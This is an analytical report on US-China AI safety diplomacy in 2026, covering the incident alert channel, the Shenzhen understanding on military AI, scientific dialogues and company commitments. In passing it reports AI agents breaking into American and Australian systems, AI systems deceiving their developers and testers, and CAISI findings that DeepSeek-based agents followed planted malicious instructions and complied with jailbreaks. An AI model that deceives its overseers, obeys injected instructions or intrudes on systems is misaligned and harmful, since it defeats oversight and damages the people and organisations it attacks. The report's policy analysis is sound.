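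A month after Lima, the two governments renewed their oldest official framework for joint research, the science and technology agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies and leaves out critical and emerging technologies, a category in which Washington includes AI. It is therefore of little use for joint work on AI safety.

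Chinese leaders kept talking about AI risks in the meantime. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) draws on Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 and Xi's speech at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. MIRI wants a treaty, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs, and speeches are easy to give. Still, officials in Beijing can quote Xi when they propose talks, which gives them some political protection at home.

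Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to AI talks, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo did not give a date or an agenda for the talks.

### What the two governments wrote in September

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

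According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House wrote that the two countries had established the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and would set up a channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists almost the same two commitments but uses "AI" instead of "SI". The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, "SI". According to Lianhe Zaobao, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

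Beijing may have got the word "respect" added to the description of US-China relations. In May, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) called for a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the phrase had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which is also how Guo describes the relationship.

News reports disagree about whether the dialogue has begun. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* described the November talks as inaugural, citing the US administration. But China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had just held their first AI dialogue, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's phrase, "the next exchange", fits the Chinese account. That first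 session was probably short, because the negotiators had four days to cover AI, tariffs, investment and the trade truce.

The commerce ministry also said that the dialogue comes under the two countries' trade consultations and that their lead trade negotiators, He Lifeng and Bessent, are in charge of it, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement helps because He and Bessent meet often, but it also means that a tariff dispute could stop the AI talks.

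The arrangement is closer to what the United States wanted than to what China had asked for. China had called for broad, multilateral rules on AI, including ethical standards, and had recently founded an international organisation for AI cooperation. The United States preferred narrow talks about safety and a warning system between particular countries. When a foreign reporter asked Guo on 28 September whether China had accepted the American approach, he repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to the United States directly.

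Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The agreement satisfied both men because it did not require either country to change what it builds.

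### What is settled about the incident channel

Both governments have committed in writing to a channel for AI incidents. Bessent has said it should be direct and let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Most of the details needed to make it work are still undecided, or at least unpublished.

Nobody has said publicly who will operate the alert system. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not identify the staff or explain what would happen after an alert. The threshold for a warning and its content are also unclear. In September, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, could not establish which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On the day of the Shenzhen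 meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* predicted that the two sides would define the details within days, but there is no public sign that they did.

Ten weeks after the September summit, outsiders could not tell whether anyone was staffing the AI channel. By comparison, the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow was working about ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in June 1963. An annex to that agreement described the circuits, equipment and cable route.

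Who answers a secure line matters at least as much as the equipment. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over an existing secure line, and Beijing declined. Chinese leaders may see silence as a way to show displeasure. An AI warning could be easier to receive than a call between ministers if it goes to technical staff with standing permission to reply, but security officials in both countries would have to grant that permission. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful during tension and would last only if the two sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.

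There is no public report that either government has used the channel. Perhaps no incident has qualified, since the AI agents that caused alarm in the autumn broke into American and Australian systems but, as far as is publicly known, not Chinese ones. A government could also have sent a warning in secret, but the missing details suggest that the channel may not be working yet.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

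In his speech on 10 November, Bessent offered to exchange best practices on testing and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command." If officials got beyond general principles, this would be the first technical exchange on AI between the two governments. Nobody has announced that it took place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times quotes two descriptions he gave of it. The broader one is that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the narrower one is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

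The narrow version would restrain the armed forces much less than the broad one. Many warships carry guns that can detect, track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. If a more capable AI system controlled such a gun, the broad version would require someone to approve each shot, while the narrow version would let the gun fire on its own. The narrow version would also let an AI system pick hundreds of targets once a general had launched the operation. Bessent probably meant something nearer the narrow version, since he went on to speak of "major military actions".

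Xinhua's account is consistent with Bessent's but doesn't confirm it. According to Rediff, Xinhua reported that Xi had asked Trump for cooperation on AI's security risks and on keeping the technology "under human control". That sentence doesn't mention the armed forces, and Xi had said much the same at the White House in September.

The leaders did not put their understanding on military AI in writing, though they did write down other commitments that day. In a joint declaration with Russia, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Their officials may have lacked the time to agree on a text about AI, or may have tried and failed. The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but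 it is a firmer commitment than the understanding on military AI because both governments published it.

TechRadar points out that before the two governments could enforce the Shenzhen understanding, they would have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who has two seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved but has hardly any control. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a missile looks the same on radar whether a person or a machine launched it. The two armed forces could describe to each other how they train officers to overrule an AI system, which would at least show whether they mean the same thing by human involvement. Kitsch Liao told VOA that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and that they should work these out "before paying a terrible price."

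At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said that the United States and China could cooperate on safeguards, but also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has described the US position in almost the same terms.

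The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026) reported that Washington proposed new duties of up to 20% on Chinese goods in late November, so tariffs will take some of the leaders' attention away from AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that both sides may prefer to show results on something easier, such as farm trade. Chris McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows.

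### What scientists have done together

Scientists in the two countries have exchanged far more than their governments have. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, and no other pair of countries wrote as many together. But the number grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate of the period. These figures cover all AI research, and safety is a small part of that, so most of the joint work probably advanced AI capabilities.

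A joint paper is a full technical exchange, because its authors share data, code and failed attempts as they write it. But most such papers come from universities, and they seldom include the methods that frontier companies use to contain their own agents.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have continued since the meetings at Ditchley Park and in Beijing. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they pointed to evidence that AI systems had deceived their developers and asked for red lines that outsiders could check. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed the Shanghai statement. Some participants advise their governments, so the statements can reach policymakers through them, but nobody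 has shown that either government changed a decision because of one.

The *International AI Safety Report* has had more official support. The countries at Bletchley commissioned it, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and experts nominated by about 30 governments advise on it. It summarises published research, which gives officials in Washington and Beijing the same evidence to start from but no unpublished results. China backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States declined to, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. This slightly reverses the usual picture, in which Washington presses for safety talks and Beijing holds back.

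Researchers who met in Singapore in April 2025, including some from American companies and Chinese universities, came closer to planning joint work. They agreed on a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The list may keep some laboratories from duplicating each other's work, but it came with no shared budget or laboratory.

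### Promises from Chinese companies

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was the only one from mainland China, though MiniMax and another Chinese company joined later. The promises were public and identically worded, so an American developer could hold a Chinese one to them. The deadline was February 2025, but the framework for open-weight models that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI did not appear until November 2026.

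In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, made a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry association. They promised to have safety teams, to test their models by attacking them and to be more open about what those models can do. The list resembles the promises that American companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Chinese firms seem to have learned from published American practice without an agreement between the governments, as they did with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is hard to tell how well the companies keep their promises, because the association has no outside inspectors.

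### Institutes that don't meet

The United States tests AI models with its allies. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, launched a network of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. Advocates of sharing safety research want this kind of collaboration with China, which was not a founding member.

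China had no national institute to send at the time. In February 2025 it presented the China AI Safety and Development Association, a loose group of universities, companies and research bodies, as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. An American institute that wanted to exchange test methods would therefore first have to find out which member runs the tests and whether that member may speak for the government.

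The US government still knows a good deal about Chinese models, because most of the leading ones are open-weight and it can test them without asking. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

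CAISI published these results, which gave China some safety knowledge because DeepSeek's engineers could read where their model was weak. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, which made it harder for a Chinese company to treat the findings as help. In a private conversation, the testers and DeepSeek could have discussed how to fix the weaknesses, and DeepSeek could have objected if it thought the tests were unfair.

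Testing without permission has limits too. CAISI can examine a Chinese model only after its release, which is too late to prevent an accident during development. Chinese institutes have even less access to American models, because the best ones are closed and their owners ban Chinese customers. China would therefore learn more than the United States from an exchange of test results for released models, which may be one reason Bessent has offered to share only practices.

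### Concerns that appear on both sides

Siddiqui and colleagues searched the 40-odd American and Chinese policy and company documents mentioned earlier for topics that officials could discuss if the dialogue turns to technical matters. They adapted categories from AGORA, an archive that sorts documents on AI governance by subject. They then read each document in its original language and recorded which risks it mentioned and which ways of governing AI it supported. They counted a subject as an overlap if it came up often in both countries' documents.

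Both sides worried about unreliable systems and about algorithms whose workings nobody can explain. Both also wanted companies, researchers and the public to help make the rules for AI, and both saw AI as a tool that could improve safety. Siddiqui and colleagues propose these as promising subjects for talks. Reliability is probably the most useful of them for the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because engineers can measure it and because an unreliable system can do damage abroad.

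The method finds shared subjects, but the two sides may still disagree about them. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese documents often use it for keeping politically unwelcome content out of a model's answers. An American and a Chinese official could agree that models must be safe when one means preventing AI agents from escaping and the other means suppressing forbidden opinions. Reading the documents in the original language reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because many are vague in both languages.

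Documents also don't show how hard anyone tries to carry them out, or what officials would be willing to tell a rival. The collection ends in April 2024, before agents could do much on their own, and it hardly covers the concerns that led to the September agreement, such as agents that break into other companies. Given the recent Chinese guidance on models that deceive their testers, a new comparison might find more overlap on those dangers. It might find less on fairness and bias, which the Trump administration has dropped from its priorities.

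### Has any competition stopped?

The two governments have barely reached parallel sharing, one of the three degrees of "replace". They have a forum where they could share safety knowledge, but they have not publicly shared any. Scientists and companies that publish their work do share in parallel, and did so before the governments began to talk.

The Lima and Shenzhen understandings come closest to sharing with limits, but neither has visibly made either country stop anything it was doing or planning. No public evidence suggests that either country was about to let AI decide on a nuclear launch in 2024, and neither country has cancelled a weapon since Shenzhen. The understandings could still matter later if an officer who objects to an automated system can cite what his president agreed to. The two countries have done no joint development.

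No public record shows that either country has delayed a model, closed a project or lifted a chip control because of an exchange on AI safety. OpenAI paused training in 2026, but it was reacting to its own accidents. The new American chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Some restraint would not be publicly visible. For example, a Chinese laboratory might have read about the Hugging Face break-in and quietly postponed a test, but it would have done so because of published information rather than the official talks.

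The two governments have suspended some competitive measures because each could hurt the other by continuing them. In November 2025, Washington suspended for a year a rule that would have extended export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists, and Beijing suspended new limits on its rare earth exports. They later extended the truce to 10 January 2027. Safety knowledge gives neither government this kind of leverage, since a government that withholds a method for containing AI agents makes an accident more likely for itself as well as for its rival.
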